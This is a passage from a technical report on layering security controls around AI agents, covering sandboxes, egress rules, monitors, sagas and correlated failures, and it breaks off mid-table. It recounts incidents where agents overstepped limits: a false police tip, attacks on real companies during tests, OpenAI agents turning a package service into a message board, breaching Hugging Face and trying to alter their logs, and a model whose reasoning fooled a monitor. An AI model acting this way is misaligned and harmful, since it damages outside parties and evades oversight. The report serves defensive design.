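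Spending and rate limits cap the total damage from bad actions that succeed. Suppose a shop lets an agent refund up to $1,000 in any 24 hours. If somebody notices a fault after three days, the shop has lost at most $3,000. The worst loss is roughly the daily limit multiplied by the days until discovery, so halving either one halves the loss. The limit has to cover the whole account, because an agent could get around a per-session limit by starting more sessions. These limits don't help when a single action, such as publishing a secret key, does all the damage.

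Staged changes limit how far a mistake spreads. A company that wants to change the settings on 10,000 servers can start with 100, watch the error rate for an hour and continue only if it stays normal. A bad change then affects only 1% of the servers if the fault appears within the hour.

A holding period gives people time to object. A bank might wait 24 hours before it sends the first payment to a new recipient, and a file service might keep deleted files for 30 days. The delay is useful only if somebody learns about the action in time, so the owner should send a notice through a channel where the agent can't read or delete it.

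### Where understanding returns

Resource-side controls are an exception to the popular trade-off that the further a control is from the model, the less it can be used to interpret an agent's actions. When an agent pays a bill, the kernel on the user's computer handles encrypted data on its way to an approved host. The bank's software decrypts that data into an order to pay $500 to a particular account. The bank can compare the order with years of earlier payments and refuse it.

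But the bank only has information about accounts and payments. If a forged invoice leads the agent to pay the wrong account, the bank may notice that the recipient is new. It can't tell whether the user meant to pay somebody else, because it never received the user's request to the agent.

Some services can detect that a request probably came from an agent. Microsoft describes a setting in Amazon's cloud that lets customers write separate rules for requests made through Amazon's MCP server. A customer could allow a person to delete a database but block the same request when it comes through that server. An agent that contacts the cloud directly would avoid the stricter rule.

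### The confused deputy

Most resource-side controls start by checking a credential, but a valid credential doesn't prove that a request is valid. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, explains why with a nearly true story from Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a folder called SYSX, so the operating system let it write there. The company's billing records were in the same folder. One user named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

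The operating system had correctly confirmed that the compiler could write to SYSX. But the compiler had authority from two sources, its own for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output. It had no way to state which authority it was using, so its own permission allowed a write that the user had no right to request. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy.

Making the compiler check file names wouldn't have solved the problem, because some users had good reasons to write to SYSX and the list of sensitive files could grow. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and give permission to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without a capability for the billing file couldn't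 choose it as the output file.

An agent is even easier to confuse than the compiler, because a prompt injection can make it use its user's credentials to carry out an attacker's request. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) gave the first formal definition of when a program is free of confused deputy attacks. It relates this property to the integrity of information flow, which the trusted and untrusted labels in FIDES protect.

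### An agent that canceled a stranger's reservation

In August 2026, ABC Australia reported that a consumer agent powered by Claude had canceled a stranger's reservation without being asked while it was booking a gym class. The agent wrote in its log that the gym's booking system had "zero authorisation checks on cancelling other people's reservations".

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, uses the case to distinguish authority from containment. The agent was allowed to use only certain endpoints, which are addresses where a service accepts one type of request, and it stayed within that limit. The missing control was on the gym's server, which should have checked that the reservation belonged to the person making the request.

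CoSAI argues that no isolation boundary would have stopped the agent. That is true of any boundary that lets members cancel their own reservations but doesn't check whose reservation each request would cancel. The gym could have prevented the cancellation by comparing the requester's name with the name on the reservation, or by using a row-level policy like the one above. In Hardy's terms, the gym's server was the deputy. It had authority over every reservation and used that authority for a caller entitled to change only one.

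CoSAI recommends tying each permission to a person, an action, a resource and a condition. An agent that delegates work to another agent should pass on the same authority or less. If a service can't express the narrower permission, it should refuse the request.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible effects

An effect is reversible if the owner can restore the earlier state before anybody has relied on the change. For example, a company can restore a deleted file from a backup. An effect is compensable if the earlier state is gone but a further action can make up for the change, as a refund makes up for a wrong charge. An effect is irreversible if no later action can restore the earlier state or make up for the change. An effect's category can change over time. For example, if a service keeps deleted files for 30 days, they can't be recovered after that.

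Many tasks combine all of these. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga for long database operations. A saga is a sequence of steps T₁, …, Tₙ in which each step that may need undoing has a compensating step C. Either every step succeeds, or the system stops after some step Tⱼ and runs the compensating steps in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

Suppose a shop's agent has to refund $60 to Sam, a customer who earned 60 loyalty points on the purchase:

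| Step | Action | Compensating step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mark the order as refunded | Mark it as paid again |
| 2 | Take back the 60 points | Add 60 points |
| 3 | Send $60 to Sam's card | Ask Sam to return the $60 |
| 4 | Email Sam a confirmation | None, only a correction |

If step 3 fails because Sam has closed the card, the system adds 60 points and then marks the order as paid. It has to add points rather than restore the old balance. Sam had 500 points before the refund and 440 after step 2. If Sam has since earned 20 more from another purchase, adding 60 gives the correct balance of 520, while restoring 500 would erase the new points. Each step also needs a unique number so that repeating a request after a lost reply doesn't pay Sam twice.

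The shop can undo the first two steps on its own, but it needs Sam's cooperation to recover the money and can't recall the email. The refund and the email therefore come last, after the other steps have succeeded. If the email fails, the shop should try sending it again instead of canceling the refund.

When a task fails partway through, a saga runs steps that compensate for the ones already completed. If the agent refunds the wrong customer and every step succeeds, the saga doesn't run these compensating steps. They are still useful once a person finds the mistake, but ordinary software should run them instead of the agent, because an agent that chose the wrong customer may also choose the wrong remedy.

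### What has no undo

After an email arrives, the recipient's server has a copy that the sender doesn't control. The "undo send" button in some email programs works only because the program holds the message for a few seconds before sending it. A second email can correct the first, but the recipient has still read it.

The owner of a leaked key can cancel it to prevent further use, but can't retrieve data that somebody has already copied with it. During a security test that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 published a credential-stealing package on PyPI, the public collection of Python packages. The package ran on 15 systems within an hour, according to CoSAI. PyPI's security systems eventually removed it, The Decoder reports. But its code had already taken credentials from a security company, and the model used them to reach more of the company's systems.

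Axios reports that after the test, AISI worked with GitHub to remove the files the agent had left behind and to notify the people it had contacted. Deleting the files reversed part of the effect, but the notices could only compensate for the deception.

### Undo as a safeguard for agents

*GoEX* (2024), an early design for software that runs agents' actions, relies heavily on undo. A person examines the result of each action and can reverse it, instead of approving the action in advance. A user can also require that a group of actions either all succeed or leave everything as it was. Undo suits files and databases, where the software has full access, but may be limited in a service such as Gmail. The design therefore adds damage confinement, which limits the harm an action could do.

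Later work found that undoing an action can itself cause harm. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that do a task correctly, are falsely accused of a mistake and then damage their work by reversing it. The paper tests three remedies with GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3 in four harnesses. The first is a written rule that requires new evidence before any rollback or deletion. The second is a gate in the harness that holds rollback and deletion calls until the agent cites new evidence or the user confirms a second time. The third is a gate that blocks the next irreversible call after detecting a failure.

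The written rule gave the best overall score, lowering it from 31.95 to 12.59 (lower is better). The gate that responded to failures prevented the most further damage, cutting two measures of it by about 74%, compared with about 72% for the gate that asked for evidence or confirmation. Asking the user again may not help here, because the person who made the false accusation may confirm it. A resource owner can avoid that problem by keeping the old version for a while, so that a mistaken rollback can be undone.

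### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved murder. The model submitted a tip claiming to have seen somebody "matching the description" near the scene, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

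Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in anywhere, open accounts, buy things, give out personal data or make destructive submissions. These instructions didn't rule out submitting forms, and an instruction only influences what a model does. The police website accepted the model's tip but marked it as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators. This resource-side control worked, but officials didn't explain why the tip went to spam, and a better-written one might have got through.

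Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, 81 days after the model had sent it. The police called the delay unacceptable. Deleting a false tip from a database is easy, but it would not have recovered the detectives' time if they had spent those weeks looking for an invented witness.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The police site could check only the text of the form. Only Anthropic could have known in advance that the form came from a test, so the strongest control would have been to block the model from submitting forms to real websites.

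### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent is a Microsoft product that investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such systems running. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026) describes how Microsoft rebuilt the agent after a series of mistakes that involved no attacker.

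In one example, an agent had instructions to pass five safety checks before deallocating a virtual machine, which means shutting it down and releasing its hardware. The logging service failed after the third check, but the agent deallocated the machine anyway, relying on its memory of an earlier case in which deallocation had been safe. The agent had a valid permission, and the approval policy didn't cover the path it used.

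In another case, the agent found a customer's secret in a code project. It repeated the secret in its report and stored it in memory with a reminder not to use it, which couldn't undo the exposure. Microsoft is now testing a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model receives them.

The new design has four layers:

1. The agent's code and tools run in a microVM, separate from the software that enforces policy.
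2. A proxy outside the microVM supplies credentials, so the code can use them but never holds them.
3. An approval rule decides which changes need a person.
4. The role of the person making the request determines which tools, resources and memory the agent can use.

The proxy's credentials resemble Hardy's capabilities because each works for only one call, destination and operation. The fourth layer addresses a confused deputy problem that arises when a team shares one agent. A junior member could teach the agent something that it later applies while working for an administrator. Under Microsoft's rule, the environment may narrow a person's authority, but the agent must never widen it.

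In Mehta and Agarwal's third layer, the agent can currently read freely, every write waits for human approval, and the system blocks deletions. They consider this safe but too blunt, since restarting a test machine and restarting a critical server need the same approval. They are building a separate guard that scores the operation, its target and the evidence for it. In the virtual machine incident, such a guard should have stopped the agent because two checks were missing. This guard is the least settled part of the design, and its scores will sometimes be wrong.

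Microsoft's documentation also describes an Autonomous mode that customers can choose once they trust the agent with a type of task, so the approval rule seems to depend on the customer's settings. Azure's own access rules also apply. When the agent lacks a permission, an administrator can temporarily lend it theirs, but according to Microsoft, Azure still refuses the action if the administrator's permissions don't cover it either. This refusal is the design's resource-side control, and it doesn't depend on the agent, the guard or the person's approval.

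Mehta and Agarwal report that they are still finding gaps. In one case, which Microsoft has since fixed, an action blocked in one tool was possible through another channel. A rule at the resource would have applied to both the tool and the other channel.

### The three cases

In case A, the developer can't undo the theft of the SSH key, but the systems that accept the key can limit what the thief can do with it. Branch protection would stop the thief from changing a project's main branch without a second person's approval, but not from reading private code. The code host will accept the thief's requests as the developer's until the developer replaces the key.

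Resource-side control helps least in case B, because the private file goes to a server the attacker controls, and the attacker has no reason to refuse it. Once the upload is complete, it can't be reversed. If the file were in a company's document store instead of on the laptop, the store could block the agent's access to it.

Controls at this stage suit Case C best. The package server could accept each token only from its owner's computer, or issue short-lived tokens so that an old one left on a disk no longer works. Without such a rule, the download succeeds and the server's log attributes it to the colleague. Anthropic has seen Claude behave similarly in practice, working around restrictions instead of stopping when data required a token or a fee. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company calls this behavior "persistence".

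## Why no single sandbox is enough

A sandbox can stop the theft in case A without anyone having to judge what the test script is for. That makes it tempting to put one strong boundary around an agent and rely on it. The argument against doing so rests on four claims:

1. A useful agent needs some channel to the outside, and harm can travel through it.
2. Some of an agent's tools run outside the sandbox.
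3. Sandboxes have flaws, and people misconfigure them.
4. Agents in separate sandboxes can affect each other through a service they share.

Any one of these four can defeat a sandbox, so the argument holds even if not all of them apply to a given agent. If none applies, the agent may need only a sandbox.

### Harm through a permitted channel

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson examined how a customer can run somebody else's program on private data without the program passing that data to anyone else. Cutting the program off from all others would work, but Lampson considered this impractical. In one of his examples, the data leaks through the bill. The program has to send its owner a number so that the owner knows what to charge, and a dishonest program can hide information in that number.

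The size of this leak depends on how many different bills are possible. If a bill can be any of 100,000 amounts, it carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, so a program would need 16 bills to leak a 256-bit secret key. If the customer accepts only four prices, each bill carries at most 2 bits and the program needs 128 bills. An agent's channels can carry far more, with millions of bits in a single file upload, and an operator who limited the channel to a few bits would also stop the agent from doing its work.

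The leak from Claude Cowork went through a channel like this, even though Anthropic said the sandbox "worked perfectly." Cowork's egress control allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers, because the product can't work without them. Those servers also store files for anyone with an account. The file with the hidden instructions contained a key to the attacker's account, and Claude used it to upload the data there. The egress control allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on its allowlist.

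Anthropic now treats approving a host as allowing everything a program can do there. It fixed the product by adding a proxy that passes requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the token issued to that virtual machine, so a request with an attacker's key fails. The proxy had to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests from other customers' requests. As a result, a program with full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy.

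Improving the sandbox with more repairs like this one would not make it sufficient. This repair worked because the harmful upload carried a different key from a legitimate one. If an agent uses the developer's own account to publish a project that contains a secret, there is no such difference to detect. Stopping that request requires limiting the agent's authority, which CoSAI distinguishes from containment.

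Sometimes the operator gives the model unrestricted network access, as AISI did for its July 2026 test, so the model has no network boundary to get past.

### Tools outside the sandbox

Anthropic first ran Cowork's local MCP servers inside the virtual machine, then moved them out. Inside, they were harder to audit and tended to break when the virtual machine changed. Some also had to run directly on the user's computer to work with other programs there, such as a database. Administrators now decide which local servers to allow, as they would with any other software. Remote MCP servers run on somebody else's machines, where a sandbox on the user's computer has no effect.

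In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker, an engineer who works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, describes a design that avoids this gap. Each agent session runs in an isolated environment that can send network traffic only to a gateway. Every tool call has to pass through the gateway, which applies rules that the model can't change. In one example, the rules allow a shop's agent to issue refunds only below $500. A prompt injection can't raise that limit, so the shop knows the most it can lose on any one refund without having to predict what the model will do.

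For agents in the cloud, this is a good answer to the problem of outside tools. However, Brooker's "box" is more than a sandbox, because it combines a network limit at the execution stage with a policy engine for tool calls. Each depends on the other, since the agent could bypass the gateway without the network limit, and the gateway would pass on any request without the policy. Brooker adds that the tools themselves must prevent an agent from using them to cause unexpected side effects, which is a resource-side control. Even with these controls, the refund rule would allow a $400 refund to a customer who wasn't owed one.

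### Flaws and misconfiguration

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three tests in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. Anthropic added a fourth on September 9. All four were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but the test environments were connected to the internet, so the models could reach real systems without breaking out of them. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the environments, knew about the connection.

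| Model | Runs | What the model did | Response to signs that its targets were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this run in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company whose name resembled the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognized the company as real and continued |
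| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package that real systems installed | Maintained that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward finishing the task. It had also replayed the internal model's run from several points. The model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped only by chance in the original run.

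Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is probably true, and it is a good reason to improve a sandbox before adding other controls. But an operator also has to know whether the sandbox is working. The earliest incident happened in January, and Anthropic didn't begin its review until July 23, after OpenAI had disclosed a breach of its own. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 runs, missed the January case. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

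A second control could have revealed the open connection much earlier. Anthropic lists two that were missing: checking every path to the internet before a test and monitoring the logs during the test.

Correctly configured software can also have flaws, like those that let a model escape a virtual machine in the Trail of Bits test. Schneier quotes the tester's warning that even a harmless-looking feature, such as a display, gives a model more to attack.

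A flaw in a sandbox does damage only if an agent uses it. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) measured how often agents do this. They gave Claude models routine tasks in sandboxes they had weakened on purpose, and put something helpful for the task outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. The scenarios were designed to tempt the models, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower.

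O’Rahilly and Kaviani reduced this rate by up to 96% by describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report weaknesses. A 96% reduction from one third would leave about 1 case in 75. A control that only influences the model can therefore make up for much of a sandbox's weakness, but it can't guarantee that the model will stay inside.

### Separate sandboxes with a shared service

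Like Anthropic's agents, OpenAI's were taking cybersecurity tests when they reached the internet, but many of OpenAI's agents worked together to do it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container with limited network access. The containers got software packages from Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted in its research network. Artifactory had internet access so that it could fetch those packages.

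In May 2026, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note in Artifactory, a package service, asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found notes like this one and added their own, turning the service into a message board. This required no software flaw, because OpenAI had given many runs the same credential, which let them write files where other agents could read them.

Agents later found flaws in Artifactory, used them to reach the internet and shared what they learned. They concluded that the answers to their test might be stored at Hugging Face. Between July 10 and 13, they used leaked credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production servers and copy four private code projects.

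The test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved, which gave the agents a reason to look elsewhere. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The table shows what happened to the main controls. Its last three rows describe tests that OpenAI ran after the incident, when it already knew what had happened.

| Result | Control | Stage | What happened |
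|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Cyber classifiers and Auto-review | Model output and tool call | OpenAI ran the test without these production safeguards |
| Absent | Live reasoning monitor | Reasoning text | OpenAI had used such monitors mainly for internal coding work |
| Absent | Separate credentials for each run | Effects | Many runs had the same access to Artifactory |
| Held | Block on direct internet connections | Execution | It refused an agent's attempt on July 9 |
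| Held | Logs of the agents' actions | Tool call | Agents tried to alter their records, but the logs that monitors read stayed intact |
| Held in part | Hugging Face's access rules | Effects | They refused some requests, but agents gained administrator-level access elsewhere |
| Failed | Boundary around the container | Execution | Two agents gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox |
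| Failed | Artifactory as a limited route to the internet | Execution | Agents gained open internet access through it in May, and again in July after OpenAI had repaired it |
| Alert, but no stop | Observation by staff in late May | Effects | A team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access, but both continued in June |
| Alert, but no stop | Network alert on June 27 | Execution | Staff traced it to the test and advised that stopping the run was not required |
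| Alert, partial response | Outage alert on July 5 | Effects | Staff took Artifactory offline and repaired it, and tests resumed on July 7 |
| Alert, then stop | Identity alert on July 19 | Effects | Staff began stopping the test within six hours, six days after the Hugging Face breach |
| Retrospective test | Reasoning monitor | Reasoning text | OpenAI says it would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach |
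| Retrospective test | Auto-review | Tool call | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
| Retrospective test | Production harness and instructions | Model and harness | They cut agents' tendency to attack infrastructure to less than 1% of its earlier level |

These retrospective results probably overstate what the controls would have achieved, because OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its searches for this kind of behavior. OpenAI also describes the results for Auto-review and the production harness as preliminary. An earlier warning would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. On June 27, staff had already worked out that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, but they let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is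 false.

A shared service can turn one agent's discovery into a problem for every sandbox. Suppose 1,000 agents work separately, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If that agent can post its method where the others will read it, all 1,000 may get out. OpenAI's agents shared credentials this way when one found 14 credentials for Hugging Face accounts and published them on the message board.

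### Was it just bad isolation?

*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) argues that the breach was an ordinary failure of security engineering. OpenAI put its agents in separate containers but gave them all access to one service that was connected to the internet. Horatau argues that nearly everything OpenAI presents as a model capability depended just as much on this environment. The cleanup also left material from the first compromise where any agent could read it, and on July 19 agents running a different model used it to regain administrator access.

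This explanation fits the evidence well. If each run had used its own read-only copy of the packages it needed, the agents would have had no message board and no service to escape through. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from this environment.

Horatau rejects the idea that agents pose a new kind of problem, but he supports the case for several controls. He points out that the makers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, expect each boundary to fail eventually, so they add other defenses and monitoring to limit the damage.

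In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, says he is refereeing other people's arguments. He criticizes OpenAI's response, including its decision to rebuild Artifactory without fixing a known flaw in the underlying operating system. He also reports that in late September, OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model after catching an agent in contact with a remote chatbot. By then OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its isolation. That work may have been unfinished, or it may be that somebody will always overlook a route, but in either case OpenAI needed another control to detect the contact.

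### Early controls fail too

Sandboxes fail, but controls closer to the model are not a reliable replacement. In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, Claude Code sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Controls near the model mostly compare an action with what the user asked for, and here the user's own prompt contained the harmful instruction. Anthropic says that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

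The prompt remained dangerous after the exercise. Staff posted it in the company's chat to discuss it, then realized that some of Anthropic's agents read that chat. They added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

An attacker can also keep trying. Against Claude Opus 4.7, the success rate of prompt injection rose from roughly 0.1% for one attempt to 5–6% after 100 adaptive ones. If every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, 100 of them would succeed at least once with probability

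1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

The true rate for one attempt could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15% before rounding, which would give 4.9–13.9% after 100 attempts. Repetition alone could therefore explain the increase, even if the attacker learned nothing from earlier attempts. An egress control that blocks a host will still block it on the hundredth attempt, unless the attacker finds a flaw in the control.

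Like OpenAI, Anthropic tested monitors retrospectively, and some failed to catch all of its first three cybersecurity incidents. The cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, but the classifiers in auto mode would have blocked only two. A new monitor that reads reasoning text missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation.

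*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) concludes from the weakness of such controls that a safe design has to assume the model is already compromised. In its design, the model runs in one process and can only propose actions. A separate process checks each proposal and carries it out if it passes, and the model cannot change the checks. Fixed rules decide most cases, while classifiers and a language model handle those that need more judgment.

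Fokou tested the design by sending 280 harmful tool calls straight to the checking process, bypassing the model. The process blocked all but three (98.9%) in its default configuration and all of them in its strictest one. This is a fair test of whether the protection works when the model provides none, and the results support Brooker's view that the decisive control should be outside the model.

However, PARALLAX assumes that an attacker can't run code on the host outside the agent system or alter the checking process. OpenAI's agents gained control of supporting software, so keeping this assumption true against agents like these requires separate defenses. PARALLAX also tracks sensitive data and saves files before destructive actions so that it can restore them. Like Brooker's box, it combines controls at several stages.

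### When one sandbox may be enough

Some tasks avoid all four problems. Suppose an agent has to clean up a public data set and draw a chart. The operator can copy the data into a new virtual machine, disconnect it from the network and delete it afterwards. One sandbox may be enough for a task like this if the following conditions hold:

- The sandbox contains no secrets, and the operator can replace everything in it.
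- It has no network connection and shares no service with other agents.
- All the agent's tools run inside it.
- The model is unlikely to be able to break the isolation software.
- People treat the output as untrusted.

The same arrangement works for testing a public software library if the operator installs its dependencies in advance. A malicious test script would have no SSH key to steal and no network connection to send one through.

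The agent's result has to leave the sandbox to be useful, so it is a permitted channel, like the bill in Lampson's example. A chart saved as an image is fairly harmless. But if the agent writes a program and the developer later runs it on a laptop, any malicious code in it runs outside the sandbox.

A sandbox without secrets isn't necessarily safe either. Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises seemed low-risk because they contained only fictional companies, but the models could harm real systems once they had a connection. The operator of a model with strong hacking skills therefore has to consider what is outside the sandbox as well as what is in it.

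The temporary containers on claude.ai nearly meet these conditions for simple tasks. They limit what Anthropic calls the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. But claude.ai can use connectors to outside services, and the container doesn't control what happens there. Most coding and office agents fall further short, because people want them to work with private files, accounts and other people's systems.

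### Which stage can stop each case

Controls at the execution stage come closest to covering all three cases in this report, but they depend on a different condition in each. When one of these conditions fails, controls at another stage have to stop the action or limit the damage.

| Stage | Case A: a test script steals an SSH key | Case B: a README tells the agent to upload a private file | Case C: the agent uses a colleague's token |
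|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | No evidence unless the model has read the script | A probe may detect the planted step, but could confuse it with ordinary setup steps | An exposure probe has nothing to detect |
| Reasoning text | A warning is possible only if the agent reads the script first | The plan may be visible but look like normal setup | The agent often writes about looking for another way in |
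| Tool call | The call looks legitimate, because the user asked for the tests | A rule about who may read the file can block the upload | A reviewing model may block the search or the use of the token |
| Command and code | `npm test` reveals nothing, and the theft may be deep in a dependency | Inspection can block the upload of a known secret but may allow an ordinary-looking file | A rule may block the search, but the download looks normal |
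| Execution | Blocking the file or the connection stops the theft | An egress control stops the upload unless the host is approved | A file rule stops the agent from reading the token unless it is in the project |
| Effects | Other systems can limit what the thief does with the key | The attacker's server accepts the file, and nobody can reverse the upload | The package server can refuse a token that doesn't belong to the user |

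## Making several controls work together

An operator who uses controls at several stages has to choose them as a set. An extra control adds little if it catches the same failures as the existing ones or fails when they do. It can also block legitimate work that the others would allow.

### What existing defenses cover

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, compare an agent to a compiler, the software that translates source code into instructions for a computer. A compiler is correct if the translated program behaves as the source code prescribes. Similarly, an agent should carry out what the user meant. They divide this goal into four properties:

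- Instruction integrity: every action follows from the user's instructions, not from instructions that somebody else planted.
- Data flow integrity: sensitive data reaches only the destinations it is allowed to reach.
- Judgment integrity: irrelevant material doesn't sway the agent's decisions.
- Tool integrity: a tool does only what it declares.

Judgment integrity requires that an agent's decision stay the same when text that doesn't change the correct answer is added to the data it reads. Formally, J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d), where J(q, d) is the agent's decision on request q after reading data d, and δ is the added text. For example, an agent that reviews a scientific paper should give the same score if the paper's author adds a sentence praising it.

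Qu and colleagues rated 11 defenses based on their designs, without testing them, and found that none fully covers all four properties. They rate CaMeL as fully covering instruction and data flow integrity, but it relies on trustworthy tools and doesn't protect the agent's judgments. NemoClaw, which runs the OpenClaw agent in a sandbox, covers only tool integrity, and only partly. Three defenses partly cover all four properties, mostly with heuristics that an attacker might bypass.

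CaMeL protects translation, the step from the user's request to a tool call, while NemoClaw protects execution. Protecting only translation doesn't stop case A, because `npm test` is the right call but still runs a malicious script. Case B can still succeed when only execution is protected, if the upload prompted by the README goes to an approved host.

Qu and colleagues argue that the four properties together are sufficient, because an attacker can corrupt only the agent's reasoning, its choice of action or the execution. This argument does not cover Case C, which has no attacker. In Case B, an instruction to follow the README might authorize the upload, because their definition allows a user to delegate trust to outside text, such as a recipe. Data flow integrity would then have to stop the upload.

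### Independent misses and common causes

If control i misses a fraction mᵢ of harmful actions and the controls fail independently, they all miss the product of these fractions, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Three controls that miss 10%, 20% and 5% would together miss

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose a common cause defeats all three controls in 5% of cases, and they fail independently at the same rates in the other 95%. The total is

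0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051, or 5.1%.

Halving the miss rate of any one control would barely change this total, but halving the common cause would reduce it to 2.6%. Testing each control separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would give miss rates of 14.5%, 24% and 9.75%, which multiply to about 0.34%, one-fifteenth of the true figure.

Agents have several likely common causes:

- The same model acts and reviews. A mistaken belief that leads the agent to a harmful action can lead the reviewer to approve it. In the tests of CARE, one Qwen model wrote harmful commands and then approved many of them.
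- Controls share a credential. A stolen token that can change both the sandbox's settings and the tool policy defeats both.
- Agents share a service, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face breach. A flaw in the service can open every sandbox that relies on it.
- One administrator manages everything. A single mistake or stolen password can then switch off the sandbox, the tool policy and the code host's branch protection.

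Separately built components don't always fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written separately from one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training made similar mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five coding agents using 23 models, and also found many shared failures.

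Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for controls on agents' actions. Yang tested AgentTrust's fixed rules and four language-model judges on 560 actions that they should block. In the table, a request for human review counts as a catch.

| Pair of controls | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
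| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent controls,

n = ln P / ln g,

where P is the fraction that all the controls miss and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. For the two models, n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3, so the second model adds about a third of a control. The rules and the model together count as about 2.1. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, since a pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek also counted as about 1.3.

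Improving one control doesn't always improve the combination. Adding rules for cloud systems reduced the rule set's miss rate by 20%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three models had missed.

These results come from ordinary test cases, so they don't show how well the controls would stop an attacker who studies them. The rules also missed 52.9% of harmful actions in an area they weren't written for, and a control that weak adds little protection even if it fails independently of the others. On another team's test set, the failures of pairs of rules and models were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

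The results also depend on what happens to actions that a control sends to a person. One model sent 47 of the 560 actions to human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. Anthropic's study found that people often approve dangerous commands, so an operator can't assume the lower figure.

### How false blocks add up

If any control can block an action, each one adds its own mistakes. Controls that wrongly block 1%, 2% and 3% of legitimate actions, independently of each other, together block

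1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.059, or 5.9%.

As with a probe's false alarms, these errors accumulate over a long task. If all three controls make them on the same legitimate actions, the total could be as low as 3%, but such controls may also miss the same harmful actions.

By contrast, a cascade, like those used with probes, produces fewer false blocks but more misses. An operator therefore has to decide for each type of action whether a miss or a false block would be worse.

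### When defenses break each other

These calculations assume that each control works the same way in combination as it does alone. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DEFENSE COMPOSER*, tested that assumption for defenses against prompt injection. They put 13 defenses into one harness and chose five stacks of four. They then tested each stack and every subset of it, which made 66 configurations, including the undefended agent. The main comparison used Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo tasks, with 40 ordinary runs and 240 attacked runs per configuration. Including further tests, the study covered 26,222 runs.

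| Defenses | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens used, relative to no defense |
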